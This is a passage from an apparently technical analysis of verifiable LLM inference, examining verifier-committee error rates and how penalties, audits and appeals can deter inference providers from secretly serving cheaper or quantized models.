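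The security analysis also relies on the stronger assumption that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. Even then, a small committee can have a dishonest majority. If 40% of the network is dishonest, a three-member committee has two or more dishonest members about 35% of the time, and three about 6% of the time. A provider that loses the vote can ask for a larger committee. By the paper's formula, a committee of about 230 verifiers is large enough to be right at least 99% of the time.

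The paper's own tests of its statistical thresholds found much higher error rates than the negligible false acceptance and roughly 0.1% false rejection that it claims:

| Limit on the share of mismatched exponents | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| 5% (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

The false-rejection rate at the chosen limit is 1.9%, which is 19 times the 0.1% in the completeness claim. A majority vote of three verifiers would reduce it to about 0.1% if their errors were independent. But all three compare their results with the same run by the provider, so more than one of them will probably reject an honest run that is unusual.

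A false-acceptance rate of 0.15% is low, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it applies only to the attacks tested, such as quantization. The mathematical analysis of the committee doesn't remove these limits, because it assumes that honest results are almost always within a certain distance of the correct one and that dishonest results are almost never within three times that distance. A slightly fine-tuned model could violate the second assumption. Adding verifiers wouldn't help, since every honest verifier would apply the same tolerance and accept the result.

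### Penalties

If the verifier can fine a provider, cheating can be unprofitable even when detection is unlikely. Suppose the provider saves an amount G on each cheated response, the verifier checks a share q of all responses, and every rejection costs the provider a penalty S. Cheating on a response adds G to the provider's profit and raises its expected penalty from q·f·S to q·d·S, where f is the false-rejection rate. Honesty therefore pays better if

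S > G / (q·(d − f)).

Yao and colleagues derive a similar inequality. If audits and voluntary challenges together cover 5% of responses and the check misses 0.1% of cheating, the chance of detection is 4.995%. With no false rejections, the penalty has to be about 20 times what cheating saves.

The penalty has to be much larger when checks are rarer and weaker. Suppose an honest answer from a 70B model costs the provider one cent, an fp8 copy saves a third of that, and an 8B model saves 89%. The verifier audits one response in 100,000 with a test like *IMMACULATE*. If the test detects 1% of fp8 responses, the penalty must exceed about $33,000. If it detects 42% of the 8B model's responses, the penalty must exceed only about $2,100, even though the provider saves more on each answer.

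A false rejection now costs an honest provider money. At the smallest penalty that deters cheating, its expected loss per response is

G·f / (d − f).

The audit rate q cancels out, so auditing less often doesn't reduce this loss. With d = 1% and f = 0.1%, an honest provider loses a ninth of what it could have saved by cheating. If f is 0.9%, it loses nine times as much as it could have saved, and if f is as high as d, no penalty can deter cheating. Yao and colleagues add that the provider's fee must cover these losses as well as its computing costs, or honest providers will leave. *Proof of Sampling* (2024), which calculates the minimum audit rate for a given reward and penalty, avoids the problem by assuming that an honest provider can never be penalized.

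A designer can reduce wrongful penalties by using the weak check only to trigger a stronger one. In *EigenAI*'s light audits, a few randomly chosen machines repeat a request but can't penalize anyone. After a formal challenge, a larger committee repeats the request and compares the output byte for byte. The provider loses its deposit only if at least two thirds of the committee find a mismatch.

Someone also has to keep checking results when there is no sign of cheating. Volunteers may stop, because a volunteer who challenges an honest result earns nothing and pays for the computation. Yao and colleagues therefore add random audits, which customers pay for through their fees.

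Increasing the audit rate only after something looks suspicious can leave room for occasional cheating. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), a provider that cheats on a share p of requests gains

p·(G − h(p)·S)

per round, where h(p) is the chance of a penalty for each cheated response and rises with p. Suppose G is one cent, S is ten cents, and h(p) is 5% plus a fifth of p. A provider that cheats every time loses 1.5 cents per round, but one that cheats on 12.5% of requests gains 0.03 cents. To make even rare cheating unprofitable, the baseline audits have to be sufficient by themselves, which here requires a penalty of at least 20 cents.

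Penalties can also discourage pointless appeals. In an example from *VeriLLM*, a rejected provider loses 2 units if it accepts the verdict, loses 10 if it appeals and fails, and earns 6 if it appeals and wins. Appealing is worthwhile only if the provider's chance of winning is above one half. If most verifiers are honest, this should be true for honest providers but not for dishonest ones.

A larger penalty can only partly make up for weak detection, because the penalty can't exceed what the provider has deposited or what a court could collect. If someone offered the provider $10,000 to alter one answer, and random audits covered one response in 100,000 with 1% detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to deter the change. Yao and colleagues treat such targeted cheating separately and argue that it costs the provider more than the fee for the task, but their calculation doesn't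 include payments from outsiders. If the customer always demanded an exact replay or a proof for an answer this important, a penalty slightly above $10,000 would be enough.
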